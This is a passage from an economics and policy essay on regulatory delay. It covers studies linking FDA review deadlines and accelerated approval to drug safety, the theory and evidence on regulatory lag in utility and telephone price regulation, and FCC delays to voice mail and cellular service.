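The most heated dispute about the 1992 law is over the review deadlines. In 2008 a study by Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn in the *New England Journal of Medicine* reported that the FDA approved many drugs shortly before the deadline, and that 14 percent of those later had severe safety problems, compared with 3 percent of other drugs. FDA staff checked the data and found mistakes.

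KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines* gives the corrected figures for drugs approved from 1993 to 2005. Of the 88 approved near a deadline, 15 percent later received a black box warning or left the market, compared with 5 percent of the 226 others. Carpenter admitted missing four or five black box warnings but said the FDA's own records were missing "a whole bunch" too.

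This is roughly 13 drugs against 11. A difference that large is unlikely to be due to chance, but moving three or four drugs from one group to the other would shrink it considerably, which helps explain why both sides argued over individual warnings.

In 2012, Carpenter and colleagues tested the link again with more years of data and more kinds of safety problem, and still found it. They also examined meetings of the FDA's outside advisers for signs of how the link might arise. They suggest that deadlines reduce the time for the last stage of a review, when officials and the company work out the label and the plan for managing a drug's risks. Officials can cut this work short without changing the decision to approve.

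Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli disputed this study too, in *Time Enough for Safety*. (Nardinelli, an FDA economist, had also written the agency's reply to the first study.) They said that the data contained clear errors and that the analysis left out obvious factors that could explain the pattern. After they cleaned the data and included those factors, they found that the relationship was neither robust nor statistically significant.

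A later study by a different group makes the deadline effect more believable. Downing and colleagues (2017) followed 222 new drugs and biologics approved from 2001 through 2010. They counted withdrawals, new black box warnings and FDA safety communications. HealthDay gives their results, each adjusted for the others:

| Feature of the drug or its review | Rate of safety events, compared with drugs without it |
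|---|---|
| Review shorter than 200 days | 0.46 times |
| Approval close to the deadline | 1.90 times |
| Biologic | 1.93 times |
| Accelerated approval | 2.20 times |
| Psychiatric drug | 3.78 times |

The fastest reviews had less than half as many safety events as longer ones, the opposite of what we would expect if speed itself were the danger. A priority drug approved a few days before its six-month deadline belongs in both of the first two rows. If the two effects multiply, its expected rate of safety events is slightly lower, at 0.87 times that of a drug with a longer review that ended well away from a deadline.

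Reviewers probably finish quickly when the evidence is good and the drug raises few questions, so the low rate for short reviews does not show that hurrying makes drugs safer. Similar sorting could explain part of the deadline effect, since a difficult application is more likely to still be under review when the deadline arrives. Carpenter's and Downing's studies did not assign drugs to deadlines at random, so they cannot rule this out.

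*Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems* (Cohen, Gurun and Li, 2020) reports that regulators around the world approve unusually many drugs in December. December accounts for 15 percent of American approvals and 21 percent of those in the paper's sample from Europe and Asia, compared with about 8 percent if approvals were spread evenly. Approvals also jump at the end of each month. They rise before Thanksgiving in the United States but not elsewhere, and before Lunar New Year in Asia but not in the West. This pattern is harder to explain by how drugs are sorted into faster review.

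No official deadline falls on these dates, and the FDA's financial year, which it uses to report its output, ends in September. Cohen and colleagues think officials are finishing pending work before a break. Drugs approved in these surges had more reported side effects, including deaths, and the December effect was worse in years when the regulator had approved few drugs earlier in the year.

They checked several other explanations. The December drugs were no more novel than others, and the pattern remained after they adjusted for disease, market size and priority status. American companies also did not seem to time their applications to get a December decision. The drugs may still have differed in some other way, but there is no particular reason why difficult drugs would reach the end of their review just before a holiday.

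The researchers roughly estimate that rushed reviews cause 1,400 to 9,000 deaths a year. This figure covers only the harm, because they could not observe the benefits. They point out that if regulators are generally too cautious, even a hasty approval could help patients on balance.

Taken together, these findings are a better argument against the form of the deadlines than against faster review. A reviewer who has fallen behind will hurry in the last weeks whether the limit is ten months or fourteen, so a longer limit would delay every drug and might leave the rush in place. Removing the limit wouldn't end it either, since officials rush before Christmas without being told to. (A fixed review clock for AI models could have the same problem.)

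More promising remedies deal directly with the bunching of approvals. Cohen and colleagues suggest spreading approvals more evenly over the year, or holding some from busy periods for a second look. The FDA could also allow a short extension when a reviewer can name a specific unanswered question, which would delay a few drugs by weeks instead of all of them by months. Hiring more staff also helps if each application then gets more hours of review before its deadline.

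### Approving drugs on less evidence

Hiring more reviewers saves time without lowering the standard of proof. Regulators can also save time by asking companies for less evidence. The FDA began doing this openly in 1992, the year of the user-fee law, with a program called accelerated approval.

Accelerated approval is for serious diseases that lack good treatments. It lets a company rely on a surrogate endpoint, a measurement that the FDA considers reasonably likely to predict a real benefit. For example, a cancer trial may measure how long a tumor takes to grow instead of how long patients live, which gives an answer sooner. The FDA can then require another trial, after the drug is on sale, to confirm that it helps. More than one in ten new drugs approved since 1992 have received accelerated approval, according to *Analysis of US Food and Drug Administration new drug and biologic approvals*.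 *Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval* notes that more than 80 percent of accelerated approvals are for cancer drugs.

Most of the time saved here is in the clinical trials, before the application. This can be much more than the FDA could save by reviewing applications faster, but it leaves open a question that a conventional trial would have answered.

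*Comparison of Duration of Postapproval vs Pivotal Trials for Therapeutic Agents* examined the FDA's accelerated approvals of drugs for 45 uses from 2009 to 2018. Trial lengths were available for 32 of these uses, 27 of them in cancer or blood disease. The trials that supported approval lasted a median of 10 months and enrolled a median of 164 patients. The confirmatory trials enrolled a median of 520, about three times as many.

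By the time of the study, the FDA had converted 19 of the 32 approvals, or 59 percent, to regular ones. The other 13 had not necessarily failed, since some confirmatory trials may have been unfinished. Conversion also does not always show that patients live longer, because the FDA can accept other evidence of benefit. But for about four uses in ten, patients had been taking, in some cases for years, a drug whose benefit was still unconfirmed.

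A failed drug can take years to remove. *Navigating the Prescription Drug Information System* gives two examples. In 2008 the FDA approved Avastin for advanced breast cancer because it had a modest effect on tumor growth. A later trial found that it did not lengthen women's lives, and it had life-threatening side effects. The FDA revoked that approval in 2011. Makena, approved in 2011 to prevent premature births, stayed on sale until 2023, although its confirmatory trial had found no meaningful benefit to babies.

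Avastin's three years might be acceptable in a program that also brings good cancer drugs to patients early, but Makena's twelve years are much harder to defend. The program depends on the company finishing the second trial promptly and on the FDA acting on the result, and a company already selling the drug has little reason to hurry. In late 2022 Congress gave the FDA clearer power to require that a confirmatory trial be under way before approval, and simplified the procedure for withdrawing drugs that fail. Starting the trial earlier delays patients' access only slightly and can resolve doubts about a drug years sooner.

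In Downing's results, accelerated approval was associated with more safety events and short reviews with fewer. This fits with accelerated approval being a riskier way to save time than reviewing complete evidence quickly. The comparison is somewhat unfair to accelerated approval, because it is used for drugs that treat very sick people, who may reasonably accept more danger. Counting safety events also misses the main weakness of accelerated approval, which is that a drug may turn out not to work.

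### The changes of 2025 and 2026

The FDA has tried to save time in both ways. In June 2025 it announced a new kind of priority voucher for companies whose products serve national aims, such as meeting a public health need or moving drug manufacturing to the United States. The agency intends to decide on their applications in one to two months instead of the usual ten to twelve. A company can submit parts of its application early, and a team of senior staff reviews the application together. The standard of proof formally stays the same.

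The first approval under the program came in December 2025, for American production of a long-established antibiotic. Because the drug was already familiar, a fast decision carried little risk, as with the generic drugs that Mulligan studied. The approval is therefore weak evidence of how the program will handle an unfamiliar drug. A target of one or two months also leaves less time for unexpected questions than a target of ten, and the studies of deadlines give reason to worry about how officials will handle a question that comes up in the final week.

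In early 2026 the FDA's leaders announced that one good trial, with supporting evidence, would normally be enough for approval, where the agency had traditionally expected two. Under the usual statistical threshold, a useless drug has a 2.5 percent (1 in 40) chance of passing a single trial by luck, but only a 1 in 1,600 chance of passing both of two independent trials. The practical difference is smaller than these odds suggest, because the FDA already approved many drugs on one trial and still expects supporting evidence. A single large trial can also be more convincing than two small ones.

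Companies often run their two main trials at the same time, so dropping one may save a lot of money but little time. Dropping a trial would then help mostly by letting companies test drugs they could not otherwise afford to test, but it would also allow the approval of some useless drugs that would have failed a second trial.

It will take years to learn how safe the drugs approved under either change are. Among the drugs that Downing and colleagues followed, the median time from approval to a first safety event was 4.2 years, so finding no safety events by 2026 would be weak evidence that the faster reviews had missed no safety problems.

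## How a lag between price reviews can reward utilities for efficiency

Unlike a slow drug review, a slow review of a utility's prices may do some good by giving the company a reason to cut costs. The company would lose that reason if the commission responded at once. Some economists have defended regulatory lag on these grounds since the late 1960s.

### What goes wrong when prices follow costs at once

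If a commission could see a utility's costs every day and set its prices to cover them, plus a fair return for investors, customers would never overpay for long. But the company would gain nothing by finding a cheaper supplier or a better way to repair its lines, because the commission would cut prices to match any savings. *A Sequential Mechanism for Direct Price Regulation* (Linhart, Radner and Sinden, 1991) makes this point about any rule that always holds a company's profit, after paying for its capital, at exactly zero.

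Joskow (2014), in *Incentive Regulation in Theory and Practice*, describes the regulator's options with a simple formula:

R = a + (1 − b)C

Here R is the revenue the company may collect, C is its actual cost, a is a fixed amount, and b is the share of any saving that the company keeps. If a and b are both zero, revenue equals cost and managers have no financial reason to make an effort. If b is 1, the price is fixed in advance and the company keeps every dollar it saves.

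A price that is fixed forever gives a company the strongest incentive to cut costs, but the regulator doesn't know how low those costs could go. To be safe, it has to set a price that would keep even a naturally expensive company in business. If the company's costs are naturally low, it makes a large profit at its customers' expense. In theory, the best rule lies somewhere between fixing the price and reimbursing costs, or lets the company choose between a demanding fixed price and reimbursement. A lag is a cruder compromise, in which the price stays fixed until the next review and the regulator then brings it back into line with costs.

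Prices that follow costs can also distort how a company operates. Averch and Johnson (1962), in *Behavior of the Firm Subject to External Regulatory Constraint*, showed that a monopoly with a limit on its rate of return does not produce at the lowest cost. For this result to hold, according to the conditions Corey (1971) quotes, the allowed return must be higher than the company's cost of capital but lower than what the company would earn without regulation. The company then uses too much capital and too little of everything else.

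For example, suppose that investors require a 6 percent return and the commission allows 8 percent. The company can do a job with a $100 million plant, which costs it $6 million a year in payments to investors, or with crews whose wages come to $5 million a year. (To keep the numbers simple, the plant never wears out.) The crews are cheaper, but the commission lets the company recover only their wages, while it can collect $8 million a year for the plant. The company makes $2 million a year more by choosing the plant, and customers pay $8 million a year for a job that could have cost them $5 million.

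Cutting the allowed return may not help. Baumol and Klevorick (1970), in *Input Choices and Rate-of Return Regulation*, examined the paradoxical claim that a company wants more capital as its allowed return gets closer to its cost of capital. Suppose a utility's return starts at 20 percent and falls by one percentage point with each additional $100 million of capital. If the commission allows 10 percent, the company will hold $1,000 million of capital, the most on which it can still earn 10 percent. If the commission allows 8 percent, it will hold $1,200 million. With no limit on its return, it would hold only $700 million. The lower limit leaves a smaller margin on each dollar of capital, so the company needs more capital to make a profit.

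Rules against overbuilding can lead utilities to keep obsolete power plants, according to a paper by the economists Gowrisankaran, Langer and Reguant, which Marginal Revolution describes in *Regulated Markets Are Slow to Handle Change* (2026).

*A Test of Two Views of the Regulatory Mechanism* (1987), a Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland working paper, points out that Averch and Johnson's model implicitly assumes the regulator monitors returns constantly. Their result depends on this assumption, but real commissions review prices every few years, so a company can profit from lower costs between reviews.

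### How a lag pays for a saving

Suppose a water company can spend $12 per household on equipment that will cut its running costs by $5 per household a year for ten years. The project is worthwhile, since it saves $50 for $12. The company starts the project right after a price review, and the commission will not reimburse the $12.

If the commission resets prices after one year, the company keeps $5 and loses $7 on the project, so it declines. If prices stay fixed for three years, it keeps $15 and makes $3, so it goes ahead. Prices are then $5 lower for customers for the remaining seven years.

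| Years until prices are reset | Company keeps | Company's profit | Does it invest? | Customers save over ten years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $5 | −$7 | No | $0 |
| 2 | $10 | −$2 | No | $0 |
| 3 | $15 | $3 | Yes | $35 |
| 5 | $25 | $13 | Yes | $25 |
| 8 | $40 | $28 | Yes | $10 |

Customers do best here with a three-year lag. A shorter lag would save them nothing, and a longer one would give the company more money than it needed as an incentive.

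If the company requires a 10 percent annual return, though, three years of savings are worth only $12.43 when it decides, barely more than the $12 cost. If it requires 15 percent, they are worth $11.42, and it would decline unless prices stayed fixed for a fourth year. But if the commission adds the equipment to the rate base at the next review, the company recovers some of its $12, so prices don't need to stay fixed as long.

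A lag helps only with costs that the company cannot pass on to customers before the next review. Joskow notes in a later article that American electricity distributors can pass a growing share of their costs directly to customers, with no profit or loss to the company. Fixing the rest of the price for three years gives a company no reason to reduce those costs.

Fixed prices also move risk from customers to shareholders, who bear any unexpected costs until the next review. Regulation Body of Knowledge's *Incentive Features and Other Properties* describes this as generally desirable because shareholders can spread their risks by owning many investments.

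### How long should prices stay fixed?

A commission doesn't know which projects a company might find, so it has to choose one interval for all of them. A longer interval makes more projects worth the company's effort but delays the customers' share of the savings from each.

Suppose that every possible project saves $5 a year for ten years, but that their costs are spread evenly between zero and $50. If prices are fixed for T years, the company will carry out the projects that cost less than 5T dollars, which is a fraction T/10 of them. Customers then save $5 a year on each of those for the other 10 − T years. Their average gain per possible project is

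(T/10) × 5(10 − T) = T(10 − T)/2

| Years until prices are reset | Share of projects carried out | Customers' gain | Company's gain | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | $4.50 | $0.25 | $4.75 |
| 3 | 30% | $10.50 | $2.25 | $12.75 |
| 5 | 50% | $12.50 | $6.25 | $18.75 |
| 8 | 80% | $8.00 | $16.00 | $24.00 |
| 10 | 100% | $0 | $25.00 | $25.00 |

Customers do best with a five-year lag, even though the company then leaves half of the worthwhile projects undone. Someone who cares equally about customers and shareholders would prefer a ten-year lag, with which the company does every worthwhile project but customers gain nothing. The disagreement about how long prices should stay fixed is therefore partly about who should benefit, which evidence about efficiency cannot settle.

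The five-year answer comes from the example's assumptions, including that savings last exactly ten years. The example also leaves out customers who would use more of the service if it were cheaper, which is a reason for a shorter lag.

### What the early theory required

William Baumol urged regulators in 1968 to make the lag official. In 1970, Baumol and Klevorick reviewed the debate about Averch and Johnson and described two models of regulatory lag. Later economists count them among those who worked out the basic trade-off, which is that a longer lag strengthens incentives but delays price cuts.

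Bailey and Coleman (1971), in *The Effect of Lagged Regulation in an Averch-Johnson Model*, found that a lag also removes a utility's bias toward capital if the allowed return equals the cost of capital. The utility then produces at the lowest cost and supplies more than an unregulated monopoly would. Under continuous regulation at the same return, it would have no preference among production methods that let it break even.

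If the allowed return is higher than the cost of capital, a short lag may change nothing. The company starts to reduce its excess capital only when the lag exceeds a certain length, and reduces it further as the lag gets longer.

For example, suppose the commission has set prices for a company that owns the plant but could sell it for what it cost and hire crews instead. Switching would gain the company $1 million a year until the next review, but after that it would lose its $2 million annual margin on the plant for good. If the company discounts the future at 6 percent, the switch is profitable only if the review is at least about 19 years away. If the commission allows a return of 6.5 percent instead of 8, the margin falls to $0.5 million and the lag needs to be only about seven years. If the allowed return is exactly 6 percent, the company has no margin to lose, so any lag makes the switch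 profitable.

Bailey and Coleman's result is therefore a weaker defense of lag than it first appears. A lag of a few years works well against excess capital when the commission has estimated the cost of capital almost perfectly. Such accuracy is hard to achieve because the return investors require changes with interest rates.

In 1974 Bailey extended the argument to innovation. *Explaining regulatory commission behavior in the electric utility industry* summarizes her reasoning as follows. Utilities do research to earn the extra profits that a lag makes possible, and regulators decide how long the lag will be. The lag resembles a patent because it gives the inventor a temporary profit, and customers get the full benefit only when the lag ends. Linhart and colleagues similarly compare the lag to unregulated markets, where a company that finds a cheaper method earns more until its rivals catch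 up.

### When a lag slows new technology

By contrast, George Sweeney argued in 1981 that a longer lag can slow a company's adoption of new technology, according to *Explaining regulatory commission behavior in the electric utility industry*. His argument assumed that regulators base prices on costs.

*Motivating Cost Reduction in Regulated Industries with Rolling Incentive Schemes* (Turner and Sappington, 2024) models a company that may discover a better routine for maintaining its network but put off using it until after the next price review. The regulator doesn't learn of the discovery until the company uses it.

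Suppose prices are reset every five years, and that the new routine costs nothing to introduce and saves $5 per household a year. The company discounts the future at 10 percent. The table gives the value of the savings it would keep, measured on the date when the routine is ready:

| Routine is ready at the start of | Used at once | Held back until the next review |
|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | $19.0 | $11.8 |
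| Year 2 | $15.8 | $12.9 |
| Year 3 | $12.4 | $14.2 |
| Year 4 | $8.7 | $15.7 |
| Year 5 | $4.5 | $17.2 |

From the third year on, the company does better by waiting. If a routine is ready in year 3 and the company uses it immediately, customers get a lower price in year 6. If the company waits, the lag delays the routine until year 6 and the price cut until year 11.

This result holds across a range of discount rates. In Turner and Sappington's model, each price period has two halves. When demand is steady, the company holds back a saving it finds in the second half unless it values a dollar in the next half-period at less than about 62 cents. With a five-year period, it would need a discount rate above 21 percent a year to value the dollar that low, which would be very high for a utility. Holding back a saving is harder in practice if many employees know about it or if auditors are likely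 to notice.

The company also has little reason to look for savings late in the period. Some regulators in Britain, Australia and New Zealand have dealt with this by letting a company keep each saving for a full five years, whenever it starts. A saving from year 4 then stays with the company through the third year of the next period. This removes the reason to hold savings back, but it also makes early savings less urgent, because a company that misses a saving in year 1 can find it in year 3 and still keep it for five years. Turner and Sappington find that customers often do better under the ordinary system when the company cannot or would not hold savings back, and often do worse when it would. They advise regulators to be cautious about switching.

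### When a company gains by wasting money

If today's costs determine tomorrow's prices, a company may even want higher costs today. Sappington (1980), in *Strategic Firm Behavior under a Dynamic Regulatory Adjustment Process*, studied a rule proposed by Vogelsang and Finsinger. The rule lets a company choose its own prices each year, as long as last year's sales at those prices would not have brought in more than last year's costs. The idea was that a company would cut its costs to profit this year, and the rule would pass the saving to customers the next.

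Sappington found that a company that looks further ahead may prefer to waste money, use inefficient methods, or spend too much on research and on increasing demand. Suppose it sells 100 units this year and expects to sell 120 next year. If it wastes $100 now, its cost per unit rises by $1, and so does the price it may charge next year. If the higher price does not reduce sales, the company collects an extra $120 next year, which is worth $109 today at a discount rate of 10 percent, so it gains $9. If sales stayed at 100 units, the waste would lose it money.

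The problem can leave customers and shareholders together considerably worse off than with no regulation at all, under conditions Sappington considered reasonable. His result concerns one particular rule and depends on the company's discount rate, its allowed return and what it knows about future regulation. *Explaining regulatory commission behavior in the electric utility industry* therefore goes too far when it summarizes the result as showing that a longer lag induces waste. In a fixed-price period of several years, a company that wastes money early bears the cost until the next review. The temptation to waste is greatest just before the review, when a wasted dollar can still raise the next set of prices.

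The theory supports a lag of moderate length, with a review that does not rely only on the latest year's costs to predict the next period's. For example, a commission can compare a company with similar ones, so that the company's prices depend less on its own spending.

### From an accidental lag to a planned one

Lag was at first mostly an accident. Commissions were slow, and neither companies nor customers asked for a new rate case as long as profits seemed reasonable. The economist Alfred Kahn wrote in 1971 that lag should be seen "not as a deplorable imperfection of regulation but as a positive advantage."

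The inflation of the 1970s upset this arrangement. If a company's input prices rise by 8 percent a year and it can improve its productivity by only 2 percent, its costs rise by about 6 percent a year. With its own prices fixed in dollars, it loses money however well it performs. Companies therefore asked for reviews more often, and Linhart and colleagues show that rate orders for the Bell telephone companies closely followed inflation. More frequent reviews weaken the incentive to cut costs.

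Baumol proposed a remedy in 1982 and Stephen Littlechild proposed a similar one in 1983, when the British government was preparing to privatize British Telecom. Prices would follow a formula between reviews:

next year's price = this year's price × (1 + inflation − X)

Inflation is measured by a general price index, which the company cannot control, and X is the productivity improvement the regulator expects. With 4 percent inflation and an X of 3 percent, the price rises by 1 percent. The British version is called RPI−X, after the retail price index.

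X also gives customers part of the expected savings before the review. Suppose price and cost both start at $100, X is 3 percent, and the company cuts its costs by 5 percent a year after inflation. After five years, the price has fallen to about $86 in constant dollars and the cost to about $77. The company keeps the difference until the review, when the regulator can pass it on to customers. If the company had cut its costs by only 1 percent a year, customers would still have paid $86, and the company would have lost money.

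Baumol wanted occasional rate cases to check the formula, and Littlechild suggested reviewing it after about five years, by which time competition might have made some of the regulation unnecessary. For electricity networks, where competition is unlikely, regulators still reset prices by examining costs in detail. Joskow describes a 2022 order for the company that serves Boston, in which a little over 100 pages set out the incentive plan and about 450 applied traditional cost regulation to find its starting point. A price cap therefore still relies on rate cases, but regulators set their timing in advance.

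Knowing the review date matters, partly because of discounting. At a 10 percent discount rate, the water company's $12 project is just worth doing if prices will stay fixed for three years. If the review is instead equally likely to come after one year or five, the average wait is still three years, but the savings are worth only $11.75 and the company declines. The possible extra savings in years 4 and 5 are discounted too heavily to offset the chance of losing those in years 2 and 3.

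More importantly, unplanned reviews don't come at random. Customers ask for one when profits are high, and the company asks for one when they are low. The lag is therefore shortest for the most successful projects, and a company that lets its costs rise can soon get higher prices. A fixed review date reduces both problems, but it also lets the company know exactly when to start holding back savings.

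A fixed date for the next price review works only if companies believe the regulator will keep to it. Once a company has invested and its costs have fallen, the regulator may be tempted to cut prices early to help customers, much as the regulator in Koh and Sanguanmoo's model would be tempted to abandon a subsidy. If companies expect this, they won't invest. Joskow's 2014 chapter notes that American legal doctrine may prevent a commission from binding its successors, so the promise may be less secure in the United States than a formula suggests.

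A company can also increase its profit during the fixed period by answering the phone more slowly or putting off maintenance. Littlechild recognized this danger but thought listing every aspect of quality would be too difficult, and proposed a general duty to maintain quality instead. Modern plans usually add specific quality targets. Without them, some of the savings that a lag rewards would come from worse service.

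Whether real utilities became more efficient under longer lags and price caps is a question for the records of electricity and telephone companies.

### What this kind of delay leaves alone

With a lag between price reviews, the water company can still install its new equipment as soon as it decides to. An approval delay holds up the equipment itself, which weakens the company's incentive to invest instead of strengthening it. Suppose the company must spend its $12 now, wait a year for permission, and only then keep three years of savings. At a 10 percent discount rate, those savings are worth $11.30 instead of $12.43, which is less than the $12 it must spend, so it no longer invests.

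Braeutigam, in *The Effect of Uncertainty in Regulatory Delay on the Rate of Innovation* (1979), analyzed this second kind of delay and found that a longer wait for permission reduces spending on research. His main example is the "Big John," a large aluminum grain car that the Southern Railway designed around 1960. The railway wanted to use the savings to cut its grain rates by an average of 60 percent, starting in August 1961. Barge operators objected, and the Interstate Commerce Commission, which regulated rail rates, gave final approval only in August 1965. The railway ran some of the cars in the meantime, but most of the benefit was delayed.

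Uncertainty also has opposite effects in the two cases. Braeutigam considers an innovation that will earn $1 million a year once the regulator permits it. If the delay is equally likely to be one, two or three years, the innovation is worth $8.22 million, compared with $8.18 million if the delay is known to be two years, because an early approval adds more value than a late one takes away. The difference is tiny, and Braeutigam notes that it could reverse if an unpredictable date makes planning expensive.

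The Big John case also shows that slow price regulation can delay innovation, because the railway needed a new, lower price to attract the extra grain. A lag between reviews is useful when a company can profit from an improvement at the old price, but it does harm by delaying improvements that depend on a new one.

Heyes (1996) studied a similar lag in environmental standards, which an agency tightens as pollution control improves. A longer lag encourages the regulated industry to do more of its own research but discourages outside developers. The industry presumably has less reason to fear that its discoveries will lead to a stricter standard, while an outside developer waits longer for a rule that would make others buy its invention.

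Regulators would create the AI equivalent of regulatory lag by letting a developer launch a model and promising not to change certain rules for a set period. The argument that a lag makes utilities more efficient does not support delaying a model's launch, which is a different policy.

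## What utility and telephone records show about lag and delay

A lag between price reviews rewards a utility for cutting costs only if the company can keep its costs below the fixed price. For about two decades after the Second World War, most American electric utilities could do this because better power plants kept making electricity cheaper to produce. Joskow (1974), in *Inflation and Environmental Concern*, argued that commissions then mainly tried to keep prices from rising, and seldom looked into the profits of a company that did not ask for an increase. From the late 1960s, inflation and the cost of controlling pollution forced companies to request increases, which led to reviews.

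*Explaining regulatory commission behavior in the electric utility industry* summarizes a model by Bawa and Sibley in which the length of the lag depends on the gap between a company's actual return and the fair one. If a wide gap brings a review sooner, a company that saves a lot of money soon loses the savings. In Joskow's account, savings help a company avoid a review, because it can go longer without asking for higher prices. The lag is then longest for the companies that save the most, which makes it a much stronger incentive to cut costs.

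Share prices give some idea of how much companies kept. Joskow (2005), in *Regulation of Natural Monopolies*, explains that investors who expect a utility to earn exactly its cost of capital will value it at its rate base. In practice, the ratio of market value to rate base varied widely and was above one most of the time. Investors therefore usually expected utilities to earn more than their cost of capital, but the ratio can't show whether the extra came from efficiency or from a generous commission.

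### When costs rose faster than savings

During the inflation of the 1970s, lag reduced the earnings of efficient and inefficient companies alike. Take again the utility with a $1 billion rate base, an 8 percent return and operating costs of $120 million a year. Suppose that the prices of fuel, labor and supplies rise by 10 percent a year while its own prices stay fixed. The table compares its return if it finds no savings with its return if it cuts its operating costs by 2 percent a year, ignoring tax:

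| Years since the last review | Return without savings | Return with savings |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.8% | 7.1% |
| 2 | 5.5% | 6.1% |
| 3 | 4.0% | 5.0% |

*Regulatory lag fallacy*, an article in the trade magazine *Public Utilities Fortnightly*, uses this kind of squeeze to argue that lag is a doubtful incentive, because the amount inflation adds to costs is unrelated to the amount better management can save. A company that is already efficient has more to fear from lag, since it has fewer savings left to find. *Regulatory lag: everyone loses*, from the same magazine, argues that managers trying to protect investors run the company inefficiently and that customers eventually pay for it. It concludes that abolishing lag would be best for everyone.

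Both articles came from universities, but many of the magazine's readers worked for utilities, which would have welcomed faster price increases. The argument about inflation also does not separate lag's effect on earnings from its effect on the incentive to cut costs. Lag was clearly bad for earnings, but in the example the efficient company still earns about $9 million more in the third year than the inefficient one, so it has a reason to cut costs. The incentive weakens if the company can get higher prices as soon as its profits fall, or if it is so short of money that it delays maintenance or a project that would pay for itself later.

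*Regulatory lag fallacy* also points out that lag discourages a company from offering a new or improved service that would raise its costs, because it cannot raise prices to cover them until the next review. Lag therefore encourages the company to cut things that customers would gladly pay for as well as waste.

Lag may have done little to reduce the bias toward capital that Averch and Johnson described, which was the other benefit theorists hoped for. Joskow reports that attempts to find this bias in company data have not been very successful. The waste researchers find comes mostly from managers who fail to keep costs down, so any benefit from lag is more likely to appear in a company's general efficiency than in its choice between plant and labor.

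### Price caps for telephone companies

The best records of a planned lag come from American telephone companies. In the 1980s and 1990s, many states stopped tying local telephone prices to a fixed rate of return. Some introduced price caps. Others chose earnings sharing, in which the company splits profits above a certain level with its customers. Others chose a rate case moratorium, the closest of these to a pure lag, in which the company and its regulator agree not to reopen prices for a time.

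Ai and Sappington (2002), in *The Impact of State Incentive Regulation on the U.S. Telecommunications Industry*, compared states from 1986 to 1999:

| Outcome | Difference from rate-of-return regulation |
|---|---|
| Modernization of the network | Greater under price caps, earnings sharing and moratoria |
| Company's costs | Generally lower under moratoria; lower under price caps and earnings sharing where local competition was strong enough |
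| Business customers' rates | Some were lower under price caps |
| Residential rates, revenue, profit and total investment | No systematic difference |

The states did not adopt these plans at random. A commission might, for example, have offered a price cap to a company that had already promised to modernize. Ai and Sappington tried to correct for this with statistical methods that predict a state's choice from other facts about it, but the quality of the correction depends on the facts used.

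If these results are right, longer lags encouraged companies to modernize and sometimes to cut costs, but little of the gain reached household bills during those years. The companies did not invest more overall, so they apparently modernized by redirecting their investment. Price caps seem to have reduced costs only when combined with competition, which itself gives companies a reason to be efficient.

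Other studies that Joskow reviews disagree about prices. Crandall and Waverman found lower residential and business rates under price caps than under rate-of-return regulation, but not under other incentive plans. Braeutigam, Magura and Panzar found lower prices under only some kinds of price cap.

Economists had also worried that companies would save money by letting service get worse. According to Joskow, earlier studies of service quality gave inconsistent results. A later study by Ai, Martinez and Sappington, covering 1991 to 2002, found that companies under incentive plans installed lines faster, received fewer fault reports and had more satisfied customers. But they also took longer to fix faults and kept fewer of their installation appointments, so it is hard to say whether customers were better or worse off overall.

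Abel (2000), in *The State Telecommunications Industry Under Price-Cap Regulation*, a review for the staff of state commissions, also found that most plans greatly modified the theoretical ideal, so they were not pure tests of the theory. Joskow notes that price caps usually cover only operating costs, and regulators still set the capital allowance in the traditional way.

The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates interstate telephone service, capped AT&T's long-distance prices. It set X, the yearly improvement it expected, by adding an arbitrary "customer dividend" to the company's past productivity growth. Rohlfs, in *Regulating Telecommunications*, notes that AT&T had faced long-distance competitors since the 1970s, and much stronger ones from the mid-1980s. A simple before-and-after comparison of AT&T's prices would therefore mix the effect of the cap with the effect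 of competition. Rohlfs also recommends starting with short price-cap terms and lengthening them as regulators gain experience.

### British price controls and the review cycle

Britain has a much longer history of such schemes. In 1855 it introduced a sliding scale that let gas companies pay a 10 percent dividend but required them to reduce it if gas prices rose above a set level. From 1867 companies that lowered their prices could also pay a higher dividend. A later study of British gas companies in 1937 found large differences in efficiency between three pricing systems, but Joskow could not see a clear link between those differences and each system's incentives.

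Evidence on the modern price controls is more favorable but still limited. Joskow cites Newbery and Pollitt, who credit incentive regulation with significant efficiency gains at electricity distributors in England and Wales in the early 1990s. These companies had only recently been privatized, which could itself have led managers to cut costs. In *Price cap regulation*, a survey for policymakers, Cowan describes the empirical literature as small.

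As theory predicts, the fixed review dates also gave companies a reason to hold back savings late in each review period. Joskow, citing the British energy regulator Ofgem, notes that a company gains much more from an early saving than from a late one, but this doesn't show how often companies held savings back.

### Multi-year plans and cost trackers

American commissions in the mid-2020s still deal with lag in two opposing ways, and many utilities are subject to both. A multi-year rate plan lengthens the lag much as a price cap does, often with yearly increases to cover forecast costs. A cost tracker removes the lag for a particular cost, such as fuel or storm repairs, by letting the company adjust customers' bills between rate cases as that cost changes.

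Trackers make sense for large costs that a company cannot control, but they can discourage worthwhile savings. Suppose a company could spend $1 million on maintenance to save $3 million of fuel. If a tracker covers the fuel but not the maintenance, customers get the whole $3 million and the company is $1 million worse off until the next review, so it has no financial reason to do the work.

### Voice mail and mobile phones

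Telephone regulators also delayed new services by refusing or postponing permission to sell them. *Valuing the Effect of Regulation on New Services in Telecommunications* (Hausman, 1997) estimates what two of these delays cost customers.

The first was voice messaging, a telephone company's version of an answering machine. AT&T, which then ran most of the US telephone system, applied to the FCC in 1981 to offer it as part of its ordinary local service. The FCC feared that AT&T would hide some of the cost in the regulated price of local calls, so that ordinary customers would subsidize the new service. It insisted on a separate system, which AT&T said would take three years to design and cost much more. Then the court judgment that broke up AT&T barred its former local companies from selling information services. The FCC had expected other firms to offer voice messaging to homes and small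 businesses, but they never did. The court relaxed its ban in 1988, and the local companies introduced the service in 1990.

Hausman's detailed account puts this delay at five to seven years. (His introduction speaks of about ten, counting from AT&T's first proposal in the late 1970s.)

Cellular telephone service was delayed even longer. The technology was ready in the early 1970s, but the FCC could not decide whether to license AT&T alone, only its competitors, or both. AT&T argued that a single company would use the radio spectrum most efficiently. Its would-be competitors wanted the FCC to exclude it, because cellular might one day compete with AT&T's local telephone monopoly. In the early 1980s the FCC settled on two licenses for each city. Service began in Chicago in late 1983, after Japan and Scandinavia had it. Hausman thinks it could have begun seven to ten years earlier.

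### Putting a price on the delays

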